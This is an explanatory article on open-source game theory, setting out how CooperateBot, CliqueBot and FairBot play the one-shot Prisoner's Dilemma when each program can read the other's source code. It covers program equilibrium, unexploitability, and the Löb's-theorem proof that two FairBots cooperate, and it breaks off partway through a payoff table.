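# CooperateBot and FairBot: Unconditional and Conditional Cooperation Between Agents That Can Read Each Other's Programs

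## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

CooperateBot and FairBot are two short programs that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's standard example of a situation in which two players would both gain by cooperating but each has a reason not to. CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent. FairBot reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate too. Researchers use the pair and a handful of related programs to study when it makes sense to cooperate in a single encounter, with no later rounds in which to reward or punish and no court to enforce a promise. This question is hard to pin down for people. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call the subject open-source game theory. They count human institutions among its possible players, since one company can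 read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code.

### Moves chosen blind

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised puzzles with the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story about prison sentences to explain the idea to an audience of psychologists. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without first seeing the other's choice. The payoffs here are as follows, with Row's first in each cell and Column's second.

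| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives an example closer to computing. Two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both do better if both open it than if neither does, but each would most like to keep their own space closed and use the other's.

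If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row gets exactly 1 more by defecting, whatever Column does, so game theorists say that D strictly dominates C. The same reasoning applies to Column, so both defect and get 0 when they could each have had 2. Defecting gains a player 1 but loses the other player 3, so when both defect, each ends up 2 worse off.

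Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. Defecting also has the better worst case, a payoff of 0 rather than −1. These arguments all compare Row's two moves while holding Column's move fixed. That is the right comparison when the players choose blind, because nothing Row does can affect Column's move.

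### From similar players to readable programs

Some people have nonetheless argued for cooperating even when the game is played only once and neither player can see what the other will do. In *Two-Person Game Theory* (1966), Anatol Rapoport argued, though not forcefully, that if both players are fully rational and know everything about the situation, they are alike in every way that matters. They will therefore reach the same answer, just as two good students do when adding the same numbers, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Row prefers mutual cooperation and should therefore cooperate. Hofstadter took up this argument in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery* (1983) and called it superrationality.

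The dispute is over whether Row may treat the players' similarity as a reason to cooperate. A defender of defection can grant that the two players will probably do the same thing and still object that Column's choice does not depend on Row's. Row would be cooperating in order to make Column have reasoned toward cooperation, which looks like a Calvinist abstaining from sin in order to have been saved. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) makes this comparison, and it presents the argument from similarity with some sympathy but leaves it unresolved. To avoid questions about free will and backwards causation, Howard proposed replacing the people with computer programs.

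The economist Ken Binmore introduced the device that makes this work in *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), where he modelled players as machines that exchange their Gödel numbers before play. A Gödel number is a whole number that encodes a text, in this case the complete description of a machine, so each machine starts with a full account of how the other works. Howard describes the numbers as written on the players' foreheads. Binmore still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. R. Preston McAfee, in an unpublished 1984 paper, and later Howard found a program that cooperates with itself and that no opponent can exploit. Howard learned of McAfee's result only as his own article was going to press.

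Tennenholtz rediscovered the same program in 2004 and supplied the definitions that later writers use. In a **program game**, each player submits a program, each program reads the other's source code, and the programs' outputs are the moves. If Row submits program A and Column submits program B, A(B) is the move that A outputs after reading B. The outcome is the pair (A(B), B(A)), and the payoff table gives each player's payoff for that pair. Every program has to produce a move, so Tennenholtz allows only programs without loops, which always stop. Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998) allows programs that may run forever and gives each player a default move for that case.

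Critch and colleagues describe two games, the Prisoner's Dilemma played by the programs and a larger game in which the designers choose which programs to submit. A **program equilibrium** is a Nash equilibrium of the designers' game. A pair of programs (A, B) is a program equilibrium if no program A′ gives Row more against B than A does, and no program B′ gives Column more against A than B does.

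The test for equilibrium is the usual one, except that it holds the opponent's program fixed instead of the opponent's move. When Row considers replacing A with A′, Column still submits B, but B reads whatever Row submits, so B(A′) can differ from B(A). Changing programs can therefore move the players from the top left cell of the payoff table to the bottom right. The dominance argument compares payoffs within a single column, so it no longer describes Row's options. Defecting still gives Row 1 more if Column's move is held fixed, but Row cannot hold it fixed. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* when they say that a player's choice can affect what the opponent does. This is less mysterious than the argument from similarity, because Column's program reads Row's program and responds to it.

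### CliqueBot

The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz each found cooperates with exact copies of itself and with nothing else. Howard called it MIRROR. The usual name now is **CliqueBot**, from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In pseudocode:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot.source:
        return C
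    else:
        return D
```

CooperateBot always outputs C and DefectBot always outputs D, whatever program they read. The table gives Row's payoff for these two programs and CliqueBot.

| Row submits | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The four numbers at the top left are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma, unchanged. The last column adds CliqueBot as an opponent. Against CliqueBot, a player gets 0 by submitting DefectBot and 2 by submitting CliqueBot, so unconditional defection no longer dominates every other choice.

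Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. Each reads a text identical to its own and outputs C, so each player gets 2. If Row submits any other program, its text differs from CliqueBot's, so Column's CliqueBot outputs D. Row then gets 0 if the new program defects and −1 if it cooperates. Both are less than 2, so Row can't gain by deviating. This holds however ingenious the new program is, because CliqueBot compares only the text of the programs.

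Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of the always-defecting program and five copies of MIRROR each play every other entrant once. With the payoffs used here, each defector finishes with 0 points and each MIRROR finishes with 8, all from its four games against the other copies of MIRROR.

Two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, because no submission earns more than 0 against a program that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that any pair of moves that is a Nash equilibrium of the original game remains one when the players submit programs that make those moves unconditionally. Letting programs read each other makes cooperation possible between self-interested players but does not guarantee it.

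The second line of the pseudocode assumes that the program has access to its own text, which is difficult to arrange. The program cannot store a complete copy of itself, because the copy would be only part of the program and therefore shorter than the whole. Howard's solution is to store half the text and reconstruct the rest by a rule. Let T be a block of instructions, and let the program consist of T followed by T in quotation marks. The instructions in T direct the machine to take the quoted passage at the end of the program and check that the opponent's text consists of that passage followed by the same passage in quotation marks. Only the program's own text passes this check. Howard also wrote the program in BASIC, with eighteen lines of instructions, eighteen lines that repeat them as data, and an END.

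This trick is closely related to a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The general result behind it is Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets machines refer to themselves "while performing other duties" (Fenner 2024, *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*). Any program in this field can therefore refer to its own source code in its definition. Many writers skip the construction and give each program its own source code along with its opponent's. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, notes that the results are the same either way. Tennenholtz traces the underlying idea to John von Neumann's account of the computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions to run and a file to read.

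Two programs do not have to be identical to recognise each other and cooperate. Howard uses this point to answer the objection that a CliqueBot and its copy are really a single player, and so are not playing a game with anybody. A program could look only at the subroutine that its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate if it matches its own. The two programs could then differ in everything else they do. One can even write two programs, P and Q, so that each recognises and cooperates with the other but neither recognises itself. I see no single shared identity in that case, and the cooperation is just as stable.

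### One comment is enough to break it

Suppose two players settle on CliqueBot independently, and Column's version carries a comment, a line for human readers that has no effect when the program runs:

```
def CliqueBot(opponent_source):
    # cooperate with copies
    if opponent_source == CliqueBot.source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Row's program reads this text, finds a line that its own lacks, and outputs D. Column's program reads Row's text, finds that line missing, and also outputs D. Both players get 0, although both wanted cooperation and chose the same way to get it.

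This pair of programs is not an equilibrium. Row could submit an exact copy of Column's program instead and get 2. But Column has the same reason to copy Row's, and if both switch at once, their programs still won't match. The players need to agree on an exact text in advance, which is easy for two people who can talk and hard for strangers. Howard noted in 1988 that a few extra spaces are enough to create a new type, and that a population of such programs splits into groups that cooperate internally and defect on each other over minute differences, which he thought "scarcely unknown in the real world". Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria of this sort "extremely fragile". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot a poor citizen.

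Loosening the comparison helps a little. A program could strip out comments and spaces before comparing, but it would still defect against a version of itself with the lines reordered or written in another programming language, and no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. Howard compares only subroutines, so differences elsewhere in the program do not matter, but a comment inside the subroutine still makes the comparison fail. Barasz and colleagues consider giving the program a list of approved texts. Someone must then decide beforehand which programs to list, and the program still has no way to evaluate one that is not on it. Oesterheld compares CliqueBot with four later programs that reach cooperation by other means. With suitable settings, those four can all cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot cooperates with none of them.

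### Unexploitable programs and sound proofs

CliqueBot does have one property worth keeping, which is that it can't be exploited. Barasz and colleagues call a program X **unexploitable** if there is no program Y for which X(Y) = C and Y(X) = D. An unexploitable program never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so the player who submits it never gets −1. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate back. DefectBot is also unexploitable, because it never cooperates.

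If an unexploitable program cooperates with a copy of itself, the two copies also form a program equilibrium. Each copy earns 2. A player who switches to another program could earn more only by defecting while the opponent cooperates, which would earn 3, but an unexploitable program never cooperates with a defector. This argument does not depend on comparing texts, and Duclaux and colleagues use it for a program that works quite differently.

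Rubinstein compares several justifications for cooperating. CliqueBot implements one of them, "I play C if and only if my opponent is like me". A less strict one, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", is closer to what most people would want. Rubinstein objects that it is not an algorithm, and that when both players adopt it, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are equally consistent with it. Simply running the opponent's program does not immediately solve this, because if the opponent does the same, the two programs simulate each other forever. FairBot instead searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it.

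A formal proof system consists of a precise language for stating claims, a set of axioms, and rules for deriving new claims from old ones. A proof is a finite string of symbols in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof line by line, though finding one can take great ingenuity. Most of this literature uses Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms about the whole numbers. It can handle claims about programs because numbers can encode a program's text and each step of its run. For example, "DefectBot outputs D when it reads this text" becomes a statement of arithmetic that is easy to prove.

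Critch and colleagues describe how a program can use such a system. A checking function takes the opponent's source code, a claim about the opponent and a string of symbols, and returns "true" if the string is a valid proof of the claim. The program checks every string up to some length in alphabetical order. This is extremely slow, but it defines precisely what "looking for a proof" means.

A proof system is **sound** if everything it proves is true. If the proof system is sound, a program that cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it is unexploitable. When the program outputs C, it has found such a proof, so the opponent does cooperate. Tangled code or misleading comments in the opponent's program do not change this, because a sound system has no proof of a false claim. The guarantee fails without soundness. For example, a system whose axioms contradict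 each other proves every claim, including the claim that DefectBot cooperates, so a program that relied on it would cooperate with DefectBot and get −1. Levine therefore states that FairBot is safe provided that Peano arithmetic proves only true facts about what the programs output.

A sound system proves only true claims, but a true claim may have no proof in the system, or only a proof longer than the program can search for. Failing to find a proof that the opponent cooperates therefore does not prove that it defects, and a program that cooperates only when it finds such a proof will sometimes defect against an opponent that would have cooperated. However, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots each find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

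## CooperateBot: cooperating whatever the other does

CooperateBot receives its opponent's source code, as every program in the game does, and makes no use of it:

```
def CooperateBot(opponent_source):
    return C
```

A player who submits CooperateBot commits to cooperating unconditionally. If the other player also submits it, both get 2. Against DefectBot, CooperateBot's owner gets −1 and DefectBot's owner gets 3.

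Against FairBot, both players get 2 again, because FairBot can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. The proof follows from the line `return C`, since nothing in CooperateBot's code depends on the opponent. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) describes this proof as very short. A FairBot with a tiny limit on proof length could still miss it. It would then defect, and CooperateBot's owner would get −1.

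### Checking each pair for equilibrium

None of these three pairs is a program equilibrium, but they fail for different reasons. The table gives the payoff to CooperateBot's owner first.

| CooperateBot against | Payoffs | Can CooperateBot's owner gain by switching? | Can the other owner gain by switching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2, 2 | Yes, DefectBot earns 3 | Yes, DefectBot earns 3 |
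| **DefectBot** | −1, 3 | Yes, DefectBot earns 0 | No |
| **FairBot** | 2, 2 | No | Yes, DefectBot earns 3 |

When both owners use CooperateBot, they get the mutual cooperation they wanted, but either could do better by switching programs alone. Any program that defects against CooperateBot would earn 3, and DefectBot is the simplest one.

The converse of the earlier result about unconditional programs also holds. Duclaux and colleagues prove that two programs that each make a fixed move are in equilibrium only if those moves were already a Nash equilibrium of the original game. When Row faces CooperateBot, Row's choice of program cannot change Column's move, so the old dominance argument applies in full. The theorem holds however much information the programs have about each other, because a fixed move does not depend on that information.

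Against FairBot, CooperateBot's owner can't earn more than 2, because FairBot is unexploitable. But FairBot's owner could earn 1 more by submitting DefectBot instead. Barasz and colleagues say that FairBot "wastes utility" here, and they designed PrudentBot, discussed later, to collect that utility.

### The arithmetic of hope

A player who likes CooperateBot might answer that the other player will probably cooperate. Let p be the probability that Column cooperates, and suppose that it is the same whatever Row does. Row's expected payoffs, the averages weighted by probability, are:

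- Row cooperates: 2p − 1(1 − p) = 3p − 1
- Row defects: 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p

Defecting earns Row exactly 1 more than cooperating, on average, at every value of p. If Row thinks Column has an even chance of cooperating, Row expects 0.5 from cooperating and 1.5 from defecting. If Row is 99% sure that Column will cooperate, the expected payoffs are 1.97 and 2.97. Greater confidence raises both payoffs by the same amount, so Row should defect however likely Column is to cooperate.

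The gap is constant because cooperating in this game always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a story with the same structure. Bill owns a blue cap and Rose owns a red one, and each likes the other's colour better. Each can keep their cap or give it to the other. If each values the other's cap at three times their own, and we count gains and losses from where they started, the payoffs are the ones used here. Even if Bill is sure that Rose will hand over her cap, that gives him no reason to part with his own, because if he keeps it he will have two.

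### When the other player responds

The calculation changes if Column's move depends on Row's. Let q be the probability that Column cooperates if Row cooperates, and r the probability that Column cooperates if Row defects. Cooperating now earns 3q − 1 and defecting earns 3r. Cooperating earns more when 3q − 1 > 3r, which is the same as

q − r > 1/3.

Only the difference matters. Compare a Column who nearly always cooperates with one who does so half the time at best:

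| Column | q | r | Row cooperates | Row defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliable, but hardly responsive** | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 2.10 |
| **Unreliable, but responsive** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Row should defect on the reliable Column and cooperate with the unreliable one. Row would still much rather play the reliable one, because it earns more there whichever choice it makes. Row's reason to cooperate is therefore that Column's choice responds to its own, not that Column is likely to cooperate.

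The threshold of 1/3 is what a player loses by cooperating divided by what the other player gains, so it varies with the payoffs. In Critch's table, each player gets 1 if both defect, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0. A player who cooperates there loses 1 and gives the other player 2, so the threshold rises to 1/2.

CooperateBot has q = r = 1 and DefectBot has q = r = 0. An opponent can expect a much higher payoff against CooperateBot than against DefectBot, but q − r is zero for both, so neither gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. If Column has submitted FairBot and Row is choosing between CooperateBot and DefectBot, then q = 1 and r = 0, so Row does better by submitting CooperateBot.

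Suppose Row doesn't know which program Column has submitted, but it is FairBot with probability s and CooperateBot otherwise. If Row submits CooperateBot, both of Column's possible programs cooperate, so q = 1. If Row submits DefectBot, only CooperateBot cooperates, so r = 1 − s. Then q − r = s, and Row does better with CooperateBot than with DefectBot if s is above 1/3. If Column's alternative to FairBot is DefectBot instead of CooperateBot, then q = s and r = 0. Row earns less in that case, but q − r is still s, so the threshold is the same.

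Duclaux and colleagues found this boundary case when they enumerated the equilibria among eight programs. In one equilibrium, each player submits CooperateBot with probability 2/3 and, with probability 1/3, a FairBot whose proof search is limited. A player who switched to DefectBot would get 3 two-thirds of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2, the same as the cooperators already earn. None of the fully cooperative equilibria they list gives CooperateBot a probability above 2/3. A player can therefore submit CooperateBot in equilibrium, as long as the player is also likely enough to submit a program that would punish a defector.

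The condition also helps show where the dispute lies over Rapoport's argument that similar players should cooperate. Suppose two players will make the same choice with probability m. If Row takes this similarity as a reason to expect the other player to cooperate when Row does, then q = m and r = 1 − m, and cooperating has the higher expected payoff when m is above 2/3. A defender of defection can accept the algebra and still insist that Row use the same probability p in both calculations, which again gives 3p − 1 for cooperating and 3p for defecting.

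A gap between q and r can also arise without responsiveness. *The Algebra of Assortativity and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Bergstrom, 2001) analyses populations in which cooperators are more likely than defectors to meet a cooperator. A companion paper, *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, describes the players as "hardwired" to cooperate or defect, so they are in effect CooperateBots and DefectBots. The type with the higher expected payoff reproduces faster, and the paper connects the way players meet to W. D. Hamilton's theory of kin selection, which explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. With the payoffs used here, cooperators earn more than defectors if their chance of meeting a cooperator exceeds that of defectors by more than 1/3.

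This explains how unconditional cooperation can spread, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to submit CooperateBot. A cooperator already matched with another cooperator would still gain 1 by defecting. Cooperators as a group do well in such a population because of whom they meet, and switching programs after the match doesn't change whom a player has met.

### Trust, altruism and conditions

CooperateBot contains no estimate of what its opponent will do, so any trust belongs to the person who submits it. People might submit it for different reasons, but the code would be the same. Barasz and colleagues mention the view that FairBot is right to cooperate with agents that "blindly trust it", but warn that anthropomorphising the programs is too tempting.

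If trust means confidence that the other player will cooperate, then it is a high value of p, and the same arithmetic applies as for hope. But people who recommend trusting someone often mean that the person will live up to the trust and would behave worse without it. That is a claim about q − r. It can justify cooperating if it's true and the effect is large enough, but it needs evidence about how the person responds to different treatment. A record of good behaviour towards everybody doesn't provide that evidence, because CooperateBot would have the same record.

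Altruism works differently, because it changes what the player is trying to achieve. Suppose Row values each unit of Column's payoff at w units of Row's own. Cooperating costs Row 1 and gives Column 3, so Row's overall gain from cooperating is 3w − 1, whatever Column does. If w is above 1/3, cooperating is the dominant choice. With w = 1/2 for both players, the table becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
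|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Row defects** | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

Row now gains 0.5 by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Barasz and colleagues note that enough concern for the other player changes the payoffs so that the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, so two CooperateBots are in program equilibrium in it, and the players would do just as well if neither program could read the other.

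The threshold for w is the same 1/3 as before, since both calculations compare a loss of 1 with a gain of 3. But altruists don't need the other player to respond. If w = 1/2, Row would cooperate even with DefectBot, because Column's gain of 3 is worth 1.5 to Row, who loses only 1.

For this reason, an appeal to altruism doesn't solve the original dilemma. The payoffs are supposed to include everything the players already care about, and Critch likewise stipulates that they include the harm from a bad reputation. Unselfish people can face the dilemma too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, players who rationally pursue any goals can each achieve less than if they had all done otherwise. Two charities with different causes could easily be in that position.

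FairBot's owner can expect Column to defect, care nothing about Column's payoff, and still end up cooperating, because FairBot acts on a proof that Column will cooperate. FairBot also gives Column a reason to cooperate, which CooperateBot can't do.

Critch and colleagues distinguish a program that looks for a proof of "my opponent cooperates" from one that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". CooperateBot satisfies both statements, although the second sounds closer to a fair exchange. Neither covers what the opponent would do if the program defected, which is where CooperateBot differs from a responsive opponent. PrudentBot adds a check of this kind by requiring proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

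### What CooperateBot does well

CooperateBot needs no proof system or access to its opponent's code, and it answers immediately. Other programs can also predict it with very little work. Critch and colleagues estimate that a hardworking undergraduate could write a rigorous proof that DefectBot always defects, and that a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample. The proof for CooperateBot is the same with the moves exchanged. Duclaux and colleagues show that a single general proof covers FairBots with every proof budget k, and that adapting it to a particular k adds only about as many symbols as it takes to write the number k. Every budget above some threshold is therefore enough to fit the proof, though they don't calculate the threshold.

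Critch and colleagues point out that a FairBot with a limited budget does not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too tangled to analyse ("spaghetti code"). CooperateBot's owner runs almost no risk of this.

CooperateBot also cooperates with opponents whose cooperation FairBot can't prove, which sometimes earns its owner more than FairBot would. Barasz and colleagues describe one such opponent, WaitFairBot. Like FairBot, it cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but its cooperation also depends on a true statement about the consistency of Peano arithmetic that Peano arithmetic can't prove. FairBot therefore finds no proof that WaitFairBot will cooperate, so both defect and get 0. CooperateBot cooperates without looking for a proof, and WaitFairBot can easily prove that it will, so both cooperate and get 2.

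Some opponents reward a program for cooperating indiscriminately. OBot, one of the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues compare, cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot. CooperateBot does so and gets 2 against OBot, while FairBot doesn't and gets 0. Such cases are a poor basis for choosing a program. Barasz and colleagues describe a similar program, TrollBot, which rewards provable cooperation with DefectBot, and they don't expect anyone to encounter a naturally occurring one.

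Suppose instead that the opponent would cooperate regardless, but its code is too tangled for FairBot to analyse. FairBot can't prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it defects. FairBot's owner gets 3 and the opponent's owner gets −1. With CooperateBot in FairBot's place, both owners would get 2, which is 1 less for CooperateBot's owner and 3 more for the opponent's. A selfish player would prefer FairBot here, but someone who cared enough about the other player's payoff would prefer CooperateBot.

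## FairBot: cooperating on proof that the other will cooperate

FairBot puts its opponent through a single test:

```
def FairBot(opponent_source):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot.source) == C":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

PA stands for Peano arithmetic. Like CliqueBot, FairBot refers to its own source code, but only to state a claim about how the opponent responds to FairBot, not to compare the code with the opponent's. Barasz and colleagues describe a variant, JustBot, that cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact source code and defects against everything else would exploit JustBot, because JustBot's code is different.

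A program that checks proofs one after another, with no length limit, stops when it finds the right one, but if there is none it runs forever and never reaches the last line. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by letting programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether PA proves a given claim. FairBots with a limited search, discussed later, need no oracle.

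FairBot is unexploitable because it returns C only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates, and PA is sound. Its owner therefore never gets −1. The owner gets 0 against DefectBot and also against CliqueBot, which outputs D because FairBot's text differs from its own.

### Two FairBots, each needing a proof about the other

It is much harder to see what FairBot does against another FairBot. Each outputs C only if there is a proof that the other will, so neither seems to have anything to start from. Duclaux and colleagues note that one might expect cooperation to require an infinite regress of proofs about proofs, and therefore expect both programs to defect. Vladimir Slepnev posted an early version of the idea, *AI cooperation in practice*, on the forum LessWrong in 2010, and one reader predicted that the proof search would use up all its steps and the program would return its default output.

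Write A for "the first FairBot cooperates" and B for "the second FairBot cooperates". By the definition of the programs, A is true exactly when B is provable, and B is true exactly when A is provable. Two outcomes seem to fit:

- Both programs cooperate, and PA proves both A and B.
- Both programs defect, and PA proves neither.

FairBot is unexploitable, so one FairBot can't cooperate while the other defects. Rubinstein's rule, "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C", had the same ambiguity. FairBot's rule instead requires the opponent to cooperate *provably*, which resolves the ambiguity.

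### Löb's theorem

Logicians write □φ for the claim that φ is provable. Levine stresses that this differs from PA ⊢ φ, which is a statement from outside PA that PA has a proof of φ. The formula □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, meaning that some number encodes a valid proof of φ. Proofs in PA can use □φ, including in hypothetical claims such as □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ".

Anyone who trusts PA believes □φ → φ for every φ, and might expect PA to prove it for every φ. Löb's theorem shows that it does not, unless it is inconsistent:

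**If PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ.**

In other words, PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it can prove φ anyway. Let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 = 1 is false, □φ → φ means that PA has no proof of 0 = 1, so PA is consistent. If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A logic with both Löb's theorem and the general axiom □φ → φ would prove everything. Provability logic, the logic of □, avoids this by leaving out the axiom. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) remarks that a reasoner without the axiom is not much like a rational human dealing with the outside world.

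Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955 to answer Leon Henkin's question of whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. The same question arises when FairBot plays an exact copy of itself, because A and B are then a single sentence P. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write the definition of FairBot in this case as P ↔ □P.

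The proof of Löb's theorem needs three rules about provability:

- **Necessitation:** if PA proves X, then PA proves □X, because PA can check a finished proof.
- **Distributivity:** PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), because one can join a proof of X → Y to a proof of X and get a proof of Y.
- **Internal necessitation:** PA proves □X → □□X, which is the first rule carried out inside PA.

It also needs a sentence L that amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Such a sentence exists by the diagonal lemma, the logical counterpart of the trick that lets a program contain its own source code. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA proves each of the following lines.

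| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | This is how L was constructed |
| 2 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 1, with necessitation and distributivity |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 3, with distributivity again |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Internal necessitation |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 2 |
| 8 | L | Lines 7 and 1, since line 7 is what L asserts |
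| 9 | □L | Line 8, with necessitation |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

Lines 3 to 6 show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The assumption in line 2 lets us go from "φ is provable" to φ, which gives line 7, "if L is provable, then φ". This is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. L is therefore provable, and φ follows from line 7.

This argument can't be used to prove every statement, because line 2 requires PA to prove □φ → φ, and for some φ it can't. Let φ be "DefectBot cooperates". PA can prove that DefectBot defects, so to prove □φ → φ it would have to prove that it contains no proof of φ. An inconsistent PA would contain a proof of every statement, so PA would in effect be proving its own consistency, which it can't do.

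### How the two proofs support each other

Suppose two identical FairBots play each other, and let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". PA can prove from FairBot's source code that if P is provable, FairBot will output C, which makes P true. This is □P → P, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves P. Each FairBot's search therefore succeeds, and both cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues call it "a tidy logical accident" that the two programs are the same here. They give a second derivation for two separate implementations, treating them as different programs throughout. With A and B as before, PA proves each of these lines.

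| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A) | The source code of the two programs |
| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of both claims yields a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Lines 3 and 2 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Line 4 and Löb's theorem |

The first line describes the two programs. Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does. Line 4 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "both programs cooperate" as φ, so PA proves that both cooperate. This gives the first program the proof of B it needs and the second the proof of A, so both cooperate and each player gets 2.

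Each program looks for a finite proof that the other will cooperate. Neither repeats the other's search, so there is no infinite regress. Both searches would end even without an oracle, because the proofs exist.

Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft that LaVictoire and colleagues date to 2012. In a forum post about their paper, Barasz and colleagues trace the algorithm itself to his 2010 post. Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, set out the argument in *AI cooperation in practice* in twelve steps, as fragments of code, with a limit on the length of every proof.

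Slepnev's programs differ slightly from FairBot. Each looks for a proof that the two programs will make the *same* move, and cooperates if it finds one. They can't be exploited either, because each cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will do the same. Against DefectBot, such a program finds no proof and defects. The two moves then match, but the program could not have proved this beforehand, because finding a proof would have made it cooperate and the moves would have differed.

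### Why the symmetry breaks towards cooperation

FairBot's code treats cooperation and defection differently, although they looked interchangeable in the puzzle. FairBot needs a proof to cooperate and defects by default. Barasz and colleagues call this a "positive criterion for action". It makes it provable in PA that a proof of cooperation would lead to cooperation.

Two proofs of cooperation can support each other, but there is no matching argument for defection. To prove that a FairBot defects, PA would have to prove that it has no proof of the opponent's cooperation. A consistent PA can't prove that a claim has no PA proof, whatever the claim, for the reason given above for DefectBot. PA therefore never proves that a FairBot defects, even though FairBot does defect against DefectBot.

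Slepnev gives an even simpler example, with one program and no opponent. The program first looks for a proof that it will return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. If that fails, it does the same for 2, then for 3, and otherwise returns 0. The program returns 1, but only because it looks for that proof first. If the programmer swapped the first two searches, it would return 2. By similar reasoning, two programs that cooperate by default and defect only if they find a proof of defection will both defect, as a later section explains.

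*A primer on provability logic* explains why the second outcome in the puzzle, where both programs defect and neither has a proof, does not occur. In the equation P ↔ □P, the P on the right appears only inside a □. For equations of this kind, if PA proves that two sentences both satisfy the equation, it also proves that they are equivalent. "0 = 0" satisfies this one, because PA proves both 0 = 0 and that 0 = 0 is provable. "FairBot cooperates with FairBot" satisfies it too, so it must be equivalent to "0 = 0" and therefore true.

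The obvious alternative is "0 = 1", which is false and unprovable, so 0 = 1 ↔ □(0 = 1) is true. That is why mutual defection looked consistent. But PA can't prove the equivalence, because that would prove its own consistency. PA can prove the equation for FairBot by deriving it from the source code. Rubinstein's rule gives P ↔ P instead, which holds for every sentence, so it doesn't determine whether P is true.

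These equations have unique solutions, so nobody has to search for proofs to find out what two such programs will do. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that efficiently works out the moves of any two agents defined in provability logic.

### Two FairBots in equilibrium

Suppose Column submits FairBot and Row considers switching from FairBot to another program.

| Row's new program | Column's FairBot | Row gets |
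|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with FairBot, and PA proves it | Cooperates | 2 |
| Cooperates with FairBot, but PA can't prove it | Defects | −1 |
| Defects against FairBot | Defects | 0 |

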